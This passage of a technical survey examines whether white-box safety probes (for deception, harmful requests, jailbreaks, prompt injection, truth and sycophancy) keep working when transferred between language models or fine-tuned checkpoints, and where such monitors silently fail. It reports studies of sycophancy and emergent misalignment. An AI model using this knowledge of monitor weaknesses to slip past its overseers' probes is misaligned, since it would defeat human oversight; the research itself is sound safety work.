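A little variation may not be enough. Suppose the last two anchors are (0, 0.1) and (0, −0.1) in the old model and should be (−0.1, 0) and (0.1, 0) in the new one, but noise moves them to (0.05, 0) and (−0.05, 0). The lower-left entry of AᵀB changes from −0.02 to +0.01, and the best fit is now the reflection. The total error is tiny in either case, so the problem can't be detected from the quality of the fit.

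This matters for safety probes because anchors are usually ordinary text. Encyclopaedia sentences, for example, vary a lot in topic but probably very little in deceptiveness. One check is to score the anchors with the old probe and see how much the scores vary. Another is to fit R separately on each half of the anchors and see whether the two versions of vR point the same way.

The number of anchors also limits how much of a direction a rotation can transfer. After centring, 600 anchors vary in at most 599 dimensions, which leaves at least 3,497 undetermined in a model of width 4,096. Alpman and Altun set R to zero in those dimensions, so a probe loses its component there instead of getting one with an arbitrary sign. In their tests, this loss alone capped the cosine between a transferred mean difference and the new model's own at values between 0.70 and 0.90.

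### Means, reflections, widths and layers

Centring subtracts each model's average activation before the fit. This removes a shift between the models that no rotation about the origin can correct. Without centring, a large average activation can dominate AᵀB, and the fit then mostly aligns the two averages. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) subtracts each language's average before aligning a model's activations for other languages with its activations for English.

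Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026, *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*) reduced and whitened the activations of 44 vision and language models, fitted a rotation between each pair of models on some inputs, and tested it on others. Between language models, the vector from one concept to another, such as from "cat" to "dog", had an average cosine of 0.91 after alignment. The average cosine was only 0.36 for the concepts' positions with each model's mean restored. For networks with random weights, the agreement between difference vectors was near zero. A mean-difference direction is also a vector between two averages, so it should transfer better than the position of either class.

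Some uses of Procrustes forbid reflections. For these, MathWorld gives the formula R = UDVᵀ, where D is the identity except that its last diagonal entry is det(UVᵀ). If the best fit is a reflection, this formula reverses the direction with the smallest singular value. On centred points, this is the Kabsch algorithm, which chemists use to superimpose molecules. They forbid reflections because a mirror image may be a different substance. That reason doesn't apply to language models, since reflecting the residual stream leaves the outputs the same. In the two-anchor example, the formula would select the quarter-turn, but only by convention. If two or more directions were undetermined, the formula wouldn't fix their signs, because reversing a pair of them leaves the determinant the same.

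The derivation can fail when the two models have different widths. If the old model is narrower, R can map its activations into the larger space without changing their lengths, and the three steps still work. If the old model is wider, AR discards part of A, so ‖AR‖ depends on R and step 1 fails. The encyclopaedia article *Orthogonal Procrustes problem* notes that this version has no known closed-form solution. Alpman and Altun use UVᵀ anyway, as do Murphy and Brostow (2026) in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*. UVᵀ still maximises the trace, and it is what the ordinary solution gives if the narrower model's activations are padded with zeros to make the widths equal.

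Aligning two models also requires choosing which layers to compare. Alpman and Altun use the layer 60% of the way through each model, to avoid tuning the choice on the new model's labels. Mean-difference probes for TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, transferred with an AUROC of 0.824 at that depth but 0.667 at 50%. The new models' own probes fell less, from 0.873 to 0.808. Depth hardly mattered on mathematics problems. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) fitted a rotation at each of 13 layers between models trained on single languages. Matching worked best in the middle layers, where the nearest neighbour of a rotated English item was the correct French one 98% of the time.

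### Agreement that the rotation creates

Psychologists used target rotation long before anyone applied it to neural networks. They rotate the factors from one study towards those from another and then compute congruence coefficients. *On Great Ape Personality Structure* recommends this for comparing personality structure across samples, with thresholds of 0.85 and 0.95 for the coefficients. But the rotation is chosen to make the two sets of factors agree, so some agreement is guaranteed. In 1967 John Horn warned that rotation towards a target could make even random data appear to support a theory, and in 1969 Humphreys and colleagues examined how much rotation capitalises on chance.

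The problem is worse in activation space because it has so many dimensions. If A and B are independent sets of 600 random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the best rotation R still gives a cosine of about 0.96 between AR and B. Random vectors in a space this large have nearly the same length and are nearly perpendicular to one another, so the two sets have almost the same shape and a rotation can closely align them. On a new pair of random vectors, the same rotation gives an average cosine of zero.

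To check for overfitting, a team can fit R on some anchor texts and measure the agreement on others, which should share no topics or near-duplicates with the first set. For Alpman and Altun's rotations, the cosine on held-out anchors was 0.60. A fit to random vectors reaches a far higher cosine on its own training pairs, but the held-out figure is much more informative because R was not fitted to those anchors.

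The other control shuffles the pairs, matching the old model's activation for one text with the new model's activation for a different text. This keeps the shape of both sets of activations but removes the correspondence between them. A shuffled fit still tends to map high-variance directions to high-variance directions, so it is a stricter control than a random rotation.

*Have I Seen Enough?* used both controls, after observing that "an orthogonal map in high dimension aligns almost anything". It fit the rotations on 150 videos and tested them on 604 examples from other videos. Over all 42 ordered pairs of models, the transferred probes had a modest median AUROC of 0.713. The median fell to 0.501 when the pairing was shuffled and 0.496 with a random rotation, so the transfer does depend on the correct pairing.

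### Canonical correlation

Before rotations became common, many researchers compared networks by canonical correlation. The method finds weights w and w′ that make the scores Aw and Bw′ correlate as strongly as possible over the n texts, then finds further pairs whose scores are uncorrelated with those already found. *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (2018) recommends it because it is invariant to affine maps and doesn't require matching individual neurons.

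*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proved the result mentioned earlier, that this invariance makes a measure uninformative when the width is at least the number of texts. With canonical correlation, for example, if the n activations are linearly independent in both A and B, some w in each produces any given list of n scores, so the correlations are all 1, even for unrelated models.

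For two unrelated sets of random activations of width d, measured on n texts, the average squared canonical correlation is about d/n, so adding texts reduces it slowly. With a width of 4,096 and 20,000 texts, it is still about 0.20. In real activations, most of the variation lies in a few dimensions and the rest are noisy. According to *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020), the noisy dimensions can also produce spuriously high correlations.

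Kornblith and colleagues argue that the invariance is undesirable in any case. Gradient descent learns fastest along high-variance directions, and networks trained from different starting weights have similar leading components. An index that ignores scale gives a match in the leading components no more credit than a match in the smallest ones. They propose centred kernel alignment (CKA), which in its linear form is

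CKA = ‖AᵀB‖² / (‖AᵀA‖ ‖BᵀB‖)

CKA is unaffected by rotations and by a common scale. Its numerator is Σσᵢ², which sums the squares of the same singular values that the Procrustes error uses unsquared.

CKA is useful for finding which layers of two networks correspond, and in published experiments it did this where canonical correlation failed. It is much less useful to someone with a deception probe, because it reduces the similarity of two whole representations to one non-negative number. You can't tell from that number where a particular direction maps in the other network or which end of it is positive.

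### Thirty transfers between six models

The largest test of Procrustes for probes is Alpman and Altun's (November 2026). They used six models (Qwen3-4B, Qwen3.5-9B, two Gemma 4 models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B), which give 30 ordered pairs. The 600 anchor sentences came from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. For each pair, they trained probes on one model's activations at the last token of the prompt, then rotated the probes and tested them on the other model.

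They report the share of the above-chance AUROC that the transferred probe keeps. If the new model's own probe scores 0.9 and the transferred one scores 0.8, the share is 0.3/0.4 = 75%, since chance is 0.5. The table gives medians for the first 12 pairs, from the Qwen and Gemma models.

| What the probe detects | New model's own mean difference | Transferred mean difference | Above-chance AUROC kept | Transferred logistic probe |
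|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests (hh-rlhf) | 0.980 | 0.978 | 99.5% | 0.978 |
| Unsafe requests among safe ones that sound unsafe (XSTest) | 0.976 | 0.970 | 98.8% | 0.911 |
| Hard mathematics problems (MATH-500) | 0.787 | 0.776 | 94.6% | 0.705 |
| True answers (TruthfulQA) | 0.873 | 0.824 | 85.6% | 0.802 |

On the 18 pairs that involve Llama or OLMo, the shares for the mean difference were 99.0%, 96.5%, 94.4% and 86.6%, so the result doesn't depend on one or two families.

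The labels in the top three rows depend only on the prompt, so a harmful request is labeled harmful for every model. Sycophancy labels also depend on the model, because a prompt counts as positive only if the model being tested changes its answer to agree with the user. For sycophancy, transferred mean differences scored 0.71, compared with 0.78 for the new model's own mean differences, and logistic probes fell from 0.82 to 0.62.

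Part of this drop comes from the two models giving in to the user on different prompts, rather than from poor alignment. On prompts where the user's opinion contradicted both models' original answers, the labels for whether each model gave in agreed only weakly (a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). This disagreement accounted for 98% of the mean difference's drop on those prompts, but over the full set of 300 prompts, 69% of the drop came from the direction itself. A perfectly aligned probe could still fail on a new model that is sycophantic in different situations, and no set of unlabelled anchors would reveal this.

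Good transfer also doesn't show that the two models have the same direction. For the mathematics problems, the rotated probe had a cosine of only about 0.13 with the new model's own probe, yet it kept about 95% of the above-chance AUROC. After Alpman and Altun corrected the cosines for sampling noise and for the dimensions that the 600 anchors don't cover, the values ranged from 0.63 for harmful requests down to 0.21 for mathematics, where the sample was small. Many directions can separate the same two classes, as with Galeone and colleagues' nearly perpendicular detectors.

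A transferred direction that ranks prompts well still needs a new threshold. Alpman and Altun set a threshold to give 5% false alarms on benign prompts from another dataset, but it gave 31% on XSTest's safe prompts. The new model's own probe did almost as badly, at 27%. When they set the threshold on XSTest's safe prompts instead, the transferred mean difference caught 81% of unsafe requests at 5% false alarms, compared with 86% for the new model's own.

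The benefit looks smaller when measured in labels. A transferred probe was worth no more than 4 labelled examples from the new model on XSTest, 19 on harmful requests, 21 on TruthfulQA and 57 on mathematics, so a team that can label sixty prompts could match it without alignment. Transferring a probe through a third model, with different anchors at each step, was less dependable. The median transfer kept at least 95.7% of the direct transfer's above-chance AUROC on each of five tasks, but the worst kept 47%.

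### Better fit, worse transfer

A rotation is a restrictive map, so it seems natural to try something more flexible. Ridge regression allows any matrix W and minimises

‖BW − A‖² + λ‖W‖²

where λ sets a penalty on large entries. W takes the new model's activations back to the old coordinates, where the old probe scores them. Alpman and Altun also tried a rotation between whitened activations, kernel regression and two neural networks. Every one of them fitted held-out anchors better than Procrustes did, and every one transferred probes worse. These are some of the results for mean differences with 600 anchors, with the AUROC averaged over the four tasks in the table above:

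| Map | Cosine on held-out anchors | AUROC of transferred probes |
|---|---|---|
| Procrustes rotation | 0.60 | 0.878 |
| Whitened rotation | 0.68 | 0.851 |
| Ridge regression | 0.71 | 0.846 |
| Rotation plus a small neural network | 0.66 | 0.853 |

Overfitting to too few anchors doesn't explain this, because Procrustes still led with 20,000.

Alpman and Altun attribute the gap to uneven shrinkage. Suppose two models have identical activations, and that over the anchors the squared values add up to 100 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second. The right map is the identity. With λ = 10, ridge regression instead multiplies the coordinates by

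100/(100 + 10) = 0.91 and 1/(1 + 10) = 0.09

The error on the anchors stays small because almost all their variation is along the first coordinate. But a probe with weights (1, 1) becomes (0.91, 0.09), which turns it by 39°. A rotation avoids this distortion because it cannot shrink one direction more than another.

The variance of the real anchors was about as uneven. With 20,000 anchors, the top quarter of the directions held 97.3% of the variance, but about 40% of the squared length of the mathematics probes and 20% of that of the TruthfulQA probes lay in the other three quarters. Ridge regression compressed the bottom quarter 7.1 times as much as the top quarter. Probes transferred by ridge regression, the kernel map and the neural map had cosines of 0.07 to 0.14 with the new model's own probes, compared with 0.43 for Procrustes. These measurements don't include the whitened rotation,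 which may do worse for another reason.

Flexible maps sometimes match or slightly outperform rotations. Murphy and Brostow computed, for each word, the direction in a model's activations that most increases its tendency to produce that word. They fitted a rotation between two models on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others that shared no stem with them. The rotated vectors steered the second model 92% as well as vectors from ridge regression. Here the test vectors were the same kind of object as the vectors used for fitting, so shrinkage would do less damage. Alpman and Altun's results are consistent with this. When they replaced SQuAD with unlabelled texts from the probe's own domain, a regression that predicted the old probe's scores directly did as well as the rotation.

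### Why mean differences transferred best

The low-variance directions that logistic and covariance-adjusted probes emphasise are also the ones that match worst between models. Alpman and Altun found that, for every pair of models and every task, directions with more variance in the old model aligned better with the new model.

They then varied the adjustment continuously, using the weights

w(γ) = [(1 − γ)Σ + γsI]⁻¹Δμ

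where Σ is the within-class covariance, s is its average variance per coordinate, and Δμ is the mean difference. At γ = 1 the weights are the mean difference itself. On TruthfulQA, moving from γ = 0.001 to γ = 1 raised the transferred AUROC from 0.602 to 0.824. The last part of that move involved a trade-off. Between γ = 0.9 and γ = 1, the AUROC in a probe's own model fell from 0.931 to 0.873, while the transferred AUROC rose slightly.

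Cross-validation on the old model therefore selects the penalty that gives the best detection on that model, and this penalty tends to be too weak for transfer.

Sampling noise explains part of the gap. At γ = 0.3, probes fitted to two halves of the same model's data had cosines below 0.2, whereas mean differences had cosines from 0.78 to 0.97. But more training data didn't close the gap on any of the four tasks, so noise isn't the whole explanation. With γ fixed at 0.1, more TruthfulQA examples improved the probe in its own model from 0.83 to 0.89 but made the transferred probe worse, from 0.72 to 0.62. The extra data apparently helped the probe use features specific to the old model.

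Alpman and Altun first suspected that logistic probes put their weight outside the space spanned by the anchors. They dropped this idea when they found that the share of a probe inside that space did not predict how well it transferred. Mean differences generally transferred better, but logistic probes did better on a set of prompt-injection attacks phrased differently from the training examples, at 0.835 against 0.781.

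### Which texts to use as anchors

The choice of anchors also affected the results of that prompt-injection test. Alpman and Altun replaced the 600 SQuAD sentences with 600 texts divided equally among prose, code, dialogue and languages other than English. The transferred mean difference's score rose from 0.781 to 0.887 and the logistic probe's from 0.835 to 0.944. The mixture also did better than 5,000 SQuAD sentences. Most of the improvement came from the dialogue and the other languages, which fits the rule that anchors can align only what varies among them. The mixture made no difference on the four main tasks, and using only dialogue as anchors lowered the TruthfulQA score.

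Unlabelled prompts from the probe's own domain raised the average over the four main tasks from 0.88 to 0.90. The largest gain was on TruthfulQA, where the anchors shared a template with the test questions, which may have made the task easier.

A team with several old models can rotate each one's mean difference into the new model, scale the results to unit length, and average them. This closed 38% to 46% of the remaining gap to the new model's own probe on the three tasks with a sizable gap. The old labels and the rotations set the signs before averaging, so the vectors shouldn't cancel the way arbitrarily signed components do. A negative inner product between one rotated vector and the rest would suggest that an alignment had flipped a sign.

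### Describing activations by their anchors

Relative representations avoid fitting a map. Moschella and colleagues introduced them in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022). They replace each activation x with its cosine similarities to a fixed list of k anchors:

r(x) = (cos(x, a₁), …, cos(x, aₖ))

Rotating a model's activation space rotates x and the anchors together, so the cosines between them stay the same. The vector of these cosines, r(x), has k entries whatever the model's width, and the j-th entry always refers to the same text, so a probe trained on r(x) in one model can score r(x) in another.

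*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) extends this to whole models. The method joins the activations from all layers into one long vector before measuring its angle to each anchor, which avoids having to match layers between models. Transferred probes kept at least 85% of their above-chance AUROC on average, but this varied widely. For predicting the correct answer to two-choice questions, AUROC fell from 0.962 to 0.959 on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and from 0.891 to 0.725 on TruthfulQA, where the transferred probe kept 58% of its above-chance AUROC.

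Rotation doesn't change the cosines, but a shift can. Suppose an anchor is at (1, 0), a positive example at (2, 1) and a negative one at (1, 1). The cosines with the anchor are 0.89 for the positive and 0.71 for the negative, so a probe can use similarity to the anchor as its score. In a second model, every activation is shifted by (0, −3). The anchor is now at (1, −3), the positive at (2, −2) and the negative at (1, −2), and the cosines are 0.89 and 0.99. The negative now scores higher than the positive, although the three points have kept their positions relative to one another.

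Alpman and Altun observed this kind of reversal. Logistic probes on uncentred relative representations from a single layer had a median AUROC of 0.43 on the differently phrased prompt-injection attacks. They attribute this to a shift in the similarities and to sign inversion between families when the average task activation is far from the average anchor. Subtracting the anchors' mean raised the score to 0.61, and Procrustes reached 0.85 on the same test. The measurement method produced the 0.43, so that score is not evidence of how either model represents prompt injection.

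They also compared Procrustes with Bakker and Louizos's all-layer version over the 30 pairs. With mean differences, Procrustes scored 0.19 higher in AUROC over the four main tasks, and it uses one layer instead of all of them. Scaling each layer's activations to the same length helped the all-layer version, so some of its deficit came from differences in activation length between layers. Relative representations have one advantage for a team with many models, since each new model needs only one pass over the anchors and no map for each pair.

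### Aligning only what the probes can read

A monitor doesn't need the whole activation to match, only the part that its probes read. Lee and Kondor use this to simplify the alignment:

1. Stack the weights of k probes from the old model as the rows of a matrix W.
2. Discard every direction u with Wu = 0, since moving an activation along u changes none of the scores. What remains has at most k dimensions. Lee and Kondor call it the probe-visible quotient.
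3. Do the same in the new model and fit a linear map between the two small spaces, using unlabelled texts that both models have read.

With eleven probes, the map relates about eleven numbers in one model to eleven in the other, whereas a full alignment relates thousands to thousands. One study used this kind of map to transfer safety probes from Qwen2.5-7B to Mistral-7B and, as a control, to a model with random weights.

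| Concept | AUROC in Qwen2.5-7B | Transferred to Mistral-7B | Transferred to random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.972 | 0.511 |
| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.926 | 0.580 |
| Content moderation | 0.890 | 0.820 | 0.512 |
| Harmful content | 0.791 | 0.773 | 0.632 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.974 | 0.669 | 0.522 |

The original probes detected sentiment and jailbreaking about equally well, but sentiment transferred almost perfectly while jailbreaking lost most of its signal. We therefore can't use a high score in the old model to predict which probes will transfer. Harmful content scored 0.632 in the random-weight control, so part of its 0.773 in Mistral may come from features of the text that even an untrained network preserves.

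Lee and Kondor also measure how well the small space covers a new direction in the old model by computing the fraction of the direction that lies in the span of the existing probes. In one experiment, they built the small space from eight probes and held out three other concepts. For privacy violations, the fraction was 0.014, and transfer to Mistral through the small space gave an AUROC of 0.677, compared with 0.929 for ordinary least squares on the full activations. For sexually explicit content, the fraction was 0.020, and the corresponding AUROCs were 0.777 and 0.903.

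Lee and Kondor consider the lower scores more trustworthy, because full alignment transfers everything and doesn't show which directions the probes cover. They call a concept a silent failure when its fraction is below 0.05 but full alignment still scores at least 0.75 on all three target models. Five of the 21 concepts were silent failures. The name is misleading because the test labels show that these five transfers worked; the problem is that a team without labels couldn't have known that they did.

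The fraction predicts these scores imperfectly. A direction with a fraction of 0.014 should score close to 0.5 through the small space, and an uncovered concept in a synthetic test did, with an accuracy of 0.52. On real text, the scores of 0.677 and 0.777 are well above chance, probably because privacy violations and explicit content tend to occur alongside harms that the eight probes cover. The restriction also slightly lowers accuracy on covered concepts, by one to three points of AUROC with eleven probes and four to seven with five.

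The coverage fraction can be computed using only the old model's probes, so it doesn't show whether the new model represents the same concept or whether the anchors have fixed its sign. A few dozen labelled examples from the new model are enough to detect a reversed probe, because an AUROC near 0 is easy to tell apart from one near 1.

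## Comparing checkpoints of one model

A fine-tuned model starts from its parent's weights, so at first both models use the same coordinates, and a team can compare directions between them without first fitting a Procrustes rotation. Further training can rotate a direction, shift all the activations, or change the coordinates, and a single cosine or AUROC doesn't show which of these happened.

### Why a successor keeps its parent's coordinates

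Training has little reason to rotate the residual stream. Suppose we rotate it gradually and adjust all the weights θ to match. The outputs stay the same, and so does the training loss L, which means that

∇L · θ′ = 0

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss and θ′ is the direction in which the rotation moves the weights. The gradient has no component along the rotation, so a small step of plain gradient descent doesn't turn the coordinates. But nothing holds them in place either. If Adam or a large step turns them slightly, neither the loss nor the usual penalty on large weights changes, so training has no tendency to turn them back.

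Edits to weights provide good evidence that successors inherit coordinates. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, fine-tuned base models on synthetic documents about an invented AI company, then added the resulting weight change to the post-trained version of the same model, a method they call grafting. If post-training had rotated the residual stream by a large angle, the weight change would have been in the wrong coordinates and should have had little of its intended effect. In Qwen3-14B, grafting raised the model's average belief that the company and its language model were real from 25% to 98%, compared with 95% after training the post-trained model directly. In OLMo-3-32B, a weight change learned before post-training had its effect on every later checkpoint they tried, including those trained by reinforcement learning, though the trained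 behaviour was weaker than after direct training.

The match is imperfect. When Nutter and colleagues trained on chat transcripts of bad medical or financial advice, the grafted model showed almost no emergent misalignment with the weight change at normal strength. It reached its highest rates only when they multiplied the change by 2.5 to 3.

How much a model's activations change with further training depends on the kind of training. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos compared base models with versions trained only by reinforcement learning. The two activations for the same prompt had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.9998, and a frozen probe's AUROC changed by at most 0.002. Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 by training on 800,000 of its outputs had average cosine similarities of 0.79 to 0.96 with their base models. Tsatsos left the reinforcement-learning checkpoints out of the main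 study because they had changed too little to test whether a probe still works after a model changes.

### Four base models and eight successors

In the main study, Tsatsos fitted a logistic probe on each of four base models and applied it unchanged to that model's two successors, the distilled model and the developer's instruction-tuned model. The prompts came from XSTest, which has 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share alarming words. For example, a safe prompt about how to kill a Python process has an unsafe counterpart about how to kill a person. Tsatsos always tested the probe on types of prompt that were not in its training data. The table gives the angle between the base model's mean difference (unsafe minus safe) and the successor's.

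| Base model | Probe on base | Distilled: frozen | Distilled: refitted | Angle | Instruction-tuned: frozen | Instruction-tuned: refitted | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 34.9° | 0.872 | 0.899 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35.1° | 0.925 | 0.948 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31.2° | 0.926 | 0.951 | 17.4° |
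| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 30.5° | 0.938 | 0.948 | 17.1° |

The directions turned by 17° to 35°, but the frozen probe's AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On OR-Bench, a separate set of toxic prompts and benign ones that sound harmful, the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053. The angle did not predict the change in AUROC. In the four distilled models, the direction turned by more than 30° and AUROC changed by about 0.01 or less, while the largest change on XSTest came with a turn of 17°.

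These results don't rule out a loss. For the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 0.045 to a gain of 0.039, and Tsatsos warns that the true uncertainty is larger because the eight test groups share most of their training data. Some of the stability may also come from the wording of the prompts. On OR-Bench, a classifier using only the text scored 0.640, and the probes scored 0.669 to 0.840 on the base models. To the extent that a probe responds to alarming words, its transfer shows only that both models represent those words similarly.

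Thresholds were less stable than AUROC. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's benign prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones. A team therefore has to reset the threshold for each new model and each new kind of prompt.

### What a rotation of 30° costs

A simple model explains why such large angles did so little damage. Suppose the safe and unsafe activations form two round Gaussian clouds whose centres are d′ standard deviations apart. A probe along the line between the centres has

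AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A probe at an angle θ to that line sees the same spread, but the centres are only cos θ times as far apart. If the refitted probe scores 0.93, then d′ = 2.09. A frozen probe turned by 30° keeps 87% of that separation, which gives 1.81 and an AUROC of 0.90. So even here, a 30° turn costs only 0.03.

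The frozen probes on the distilled models kept 88% to 98% of the refitted probe's separation, more than the 82% to 86% this model predicts. This may be because part of the rotation was perpendicular to the probe's weights, where it doesn't affect the score. The evidence for this is weak, though, because it comes from four families, and on the instruction-tuned models the probes kept more than predicted in two families and less in the other two.

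To test whether the safety direction had turned unusually far, Tsatsos also built 38 control directions in the same way from labels unrelated to safety. Thirty-five came from dividing the eight groups of prompts into two sets of four. The other three came from whether a prompt began with "How", contained a capitalised word after the first, or was longer than the median. Under distillation, the safety direction turned slightly more than all 35 group-split directions in three families and slightly less in the fourth. The direction for prompt length turned further than the safety direction in every family. Without the controls, a researcher might have concluded that distillation had specifically disturbed the model's representation of harm.

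The controls don't show whether a single rotation moved all the directions or each direction changed separately. To test this, a team could fit a Procrustes rotation between the checkpoints on neutral texts and measure how much of the angle remains after applying it.

The angles also depend on how the coordinates are scaled, because a few very large coordinates can dominate a cosine. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its distilled successor, the unscaled cosine ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts were left out. Tsatsos therefore divided each coordinate by its standard deviation in the base model, which gave a stable cosine of 0.82. Using each model's own standard deviations instead changed the cosines by at most 0.013. The unscaled cosines averaged 0.88 to 0.98 across the four families, so they would have suggested less rotation.

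### Correcting a cosine for sampling noise

A team can estimate how much sampling noise has lowered a cosine and correct for it. Let the estimates at checkpoints a and b be v_a + e_a and v_b + e_b, where e_a and e_b are independent errors. In high dimensions, the errors are nearly perpendicular to each other and to the true directions, so

observed cosine ≈ cos(v_a, v_b) · √(r_a r_b)

with r_a = ‖v_a‖² / (‖v_a‖² + ‖e_a‖²) and r_b defined in the same way. These are called reliabilities. To estimate r_a, split the texts into two halves, compute a direction from each half at checkpoint a, and take the cosine between them.

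Suppose this split-half cosine is 0.8 at the old checkpoint and 0.9 at the new one, and that a direction from one half at the old checkpoint has a cosine of 0.72 with a direction from the other half at the new one. The corrected cosine is

0.72 / √(0.8 · 0.9) ≈ 0.85

The angle falls from 44° to 32°, so about a quarter of the apparent rotation was noise.

If the cosine of 0.72 came from directions estimated on all the texts, the reliabilities must also be for directions estimated on all the texts. Converting them with the formula 2r/(1 + r) gives 0.89 and 0.95, and the corrected cosine is then 0.78.

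The errors also have to be independent. If both checkpoints are run on the same texts, an unrepresentative sample can shift both estimates in the same direction. The observed cosine is then too high before correction, and the correction can raise it above 1. Using different halves of the texts for the two checkpoints avoids this. The correction also becomes unstable when the reliabilities are low. If both are 0.1, it multiplies the observed cosine, and any error in it, by ten. Principal components with a small eigengap will often have low reliability.

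Tsatsos ran a split-half check with 200 random splits, and no cosine changed by more than 0.03. Noise therefore doesn't explain the rotations under distillation.

### Splitting a change in score

Angles describe the directions, but a monitor acts on scores. Let x_a and x_b be the activations for the same input at the old and new checkpoints, and let w_a and w_b be the weights of probes fitted at each. The change in score splits exactly into two parts:

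w_b·x_b − w_a·x_a = w_a·(x_b − x_a) + (w_b − w_a)·x_b

The activation term, w_a·(x_b − x_a), is the change a frozen probe measures. The probe term, (w_b − w_a)·x_b, is the additional change from refitting the probe. If the probes have offsets, the change in offset is part of the probe term.

Suppose fine-tuning does nothing but rotate the model by 37°. Let the old weights be (1, 0) and the old activation (2, 0), and let the new ones be (0.8, 0.6) and (1.6, 1.2). Each probe gives its own model a score of 2, so the total change is zero. But the activation term is 1.6 − 2 = −0.4, and the probe term is

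(−0.2)(1.6) + (0.6)(1.2) = +0.4

The frozen probe records a drop of 0.4 that refitting exactly cancels.

The identity can also be written in the other order, with the probe changing first:

w_b·x_b − w_a·x_a = (w_b − w_a)·x_a + w_b·(x_b − x_a)

In the example, the probe now contributes −0.4 and the activations +0.4, which reverses both signs. The two versions differ by (w_b − w_a)·(x_b − x_a), an interaction that can't be attributed to either change alone. Someone who says "most of the drop came from the activations" therefore has to state the order or show that the interaction is small.

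### Models playing Darwin

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, collected all four scores that this split requires. They wanted to know whether a model that speaks as Darwin, and so denies modern biology, also represents the modern facts as false. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 300 in-character answers for each of 30 personas. Then they scored 14,400 statements with a truth probe fitted on the original model and another fitted on the persona model. These are the average scores at layer 30:

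| | Original model's probe | Persona model's probe |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | −0.891 | −1.317 |
| Persona model | −1.242 | −1.606 |

If each model is scored with its own probe, the average falls by 0.715. Changing the activations first and the probe second gives an activation term of −1.242 + 0.891 = −0.351 and a probe term of −1.606 + 1.242 = −0.364. Changing the probe first gives a probe term of −0.426 and an activation term of −0.289. The interaction is only 0.062, so roughly half of the fall comes from changing the probe in either order.

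This happened even though the two probes' weights had a cosine of about 0.97. Such similar probes can still have different offsets, and averaging over thousands of statements doesn't remove a constant difference. The probes ranked statements almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.99 between their scores on the model trained as Darwin. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore base their conclusions on contrasts between kinds of statement, which a shared offset doesn't affect. They compare false claims that Darwin's contemporaries believed with false claims they would have rejected.

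### Larger rotations and the choice of scale

Emergent misalignment rotated the truth direction much further. Sturgeon and colleagues compared the refitted truth probes of three models trained on bad medical advice with those of the original models. The cosine similarities were 0.35 for Qwen2.5-14B, 0.49 for Qwen3-8B and 0.58 for Llama 3.3 70B.

They contrast these values with the 0.97 for persona training, but that figure comes from layer 30 of Llama and the 0.58 comes from layer 56. At layer 56, persona training gave an average cosine of 0.82. Open Character Training, a heavier method that also trains the model on descriptions of itself in character, gave 0.40. Emergent misalignment therefore rotated the direction more than ordinary persona training, but Open Character Training rotated it even more, so a large rotation is not specific to misalignment.

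A rotation of the whole coordinate system probably does not explain the low cosines. The misaligned models were made with low-rank adapters, which are small additions to the weight matrices that normally do not change the token embeddings. If the embeddings are unchanged, the residual stream starts in the old coordinates for every token, which rules out every rotation except the identity.

When the truth direction rotates this far, a refitted probe might give false statements higher scores only because it measures something else. Sturgeon and colleagues checked for this by scoring the misaligned models with the original model's probe, on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. The table gives the rise in score for statements that deny historical atrocities.

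| Model | Refitted probe and scale | Frozen probe and scale |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | +0.41 | +0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B | +0.16 | +0.52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.29 | +0.48 |

The frozen column contains only the activation term, so its rise means the activations moved towards the "true" end of the original direction. But the frozen scores also include any shift shared by all statements. The published check covers two kinds of historical falsehood and no neutral statements, so part of the rise could come from such a shift. Refitting the scale removes it, which may be why the refitted numbers are smaller.

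The choice of scale matters even more for character training. At layer 56 of Llama, Sturgeon and colleagues measured how much further the era's false beliefs had moved towards "true" than other false statements had. With a refitted probe, the difference was 0.20. With the frozen probe and frozen scale, it was 0.04. With the frozen direction and a refitted scale, it was 0.39. The scaled score is

(w·x − m₀) / (m₁ − m₀)

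where m₀ and m₁ are the average scores of false and true statements. If training brings true and false statements closer together along w, the denominator shrinks and the same movement counts for more. A movement of 0.2 is 0.05 of a gap of 4, but 0.4 of a gap of 0.5. All three results have the same sign, so the direction of the effect is well supported, but its size depends heavily on the scale.

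The frozen probe may also have missed a real change. The refitted probe showed that character training made modern facts look less true if the character's era would have rejected them. The frozen probe did not confirm this, but the trained models denied modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model, which supports the refitted result.

### Harmfulness directions during pretraining

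Coordinates and representations have far more time to change over a whole pretraining run. Researchers tracked harmfulness directions across 39 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, from random starting weights to the finished Instruct model. At each checkpoint, they computed mean differences at layer 15 between ordinary harmless instructions and seven kinds of harmful prompt, such as hate speech and financial crime.

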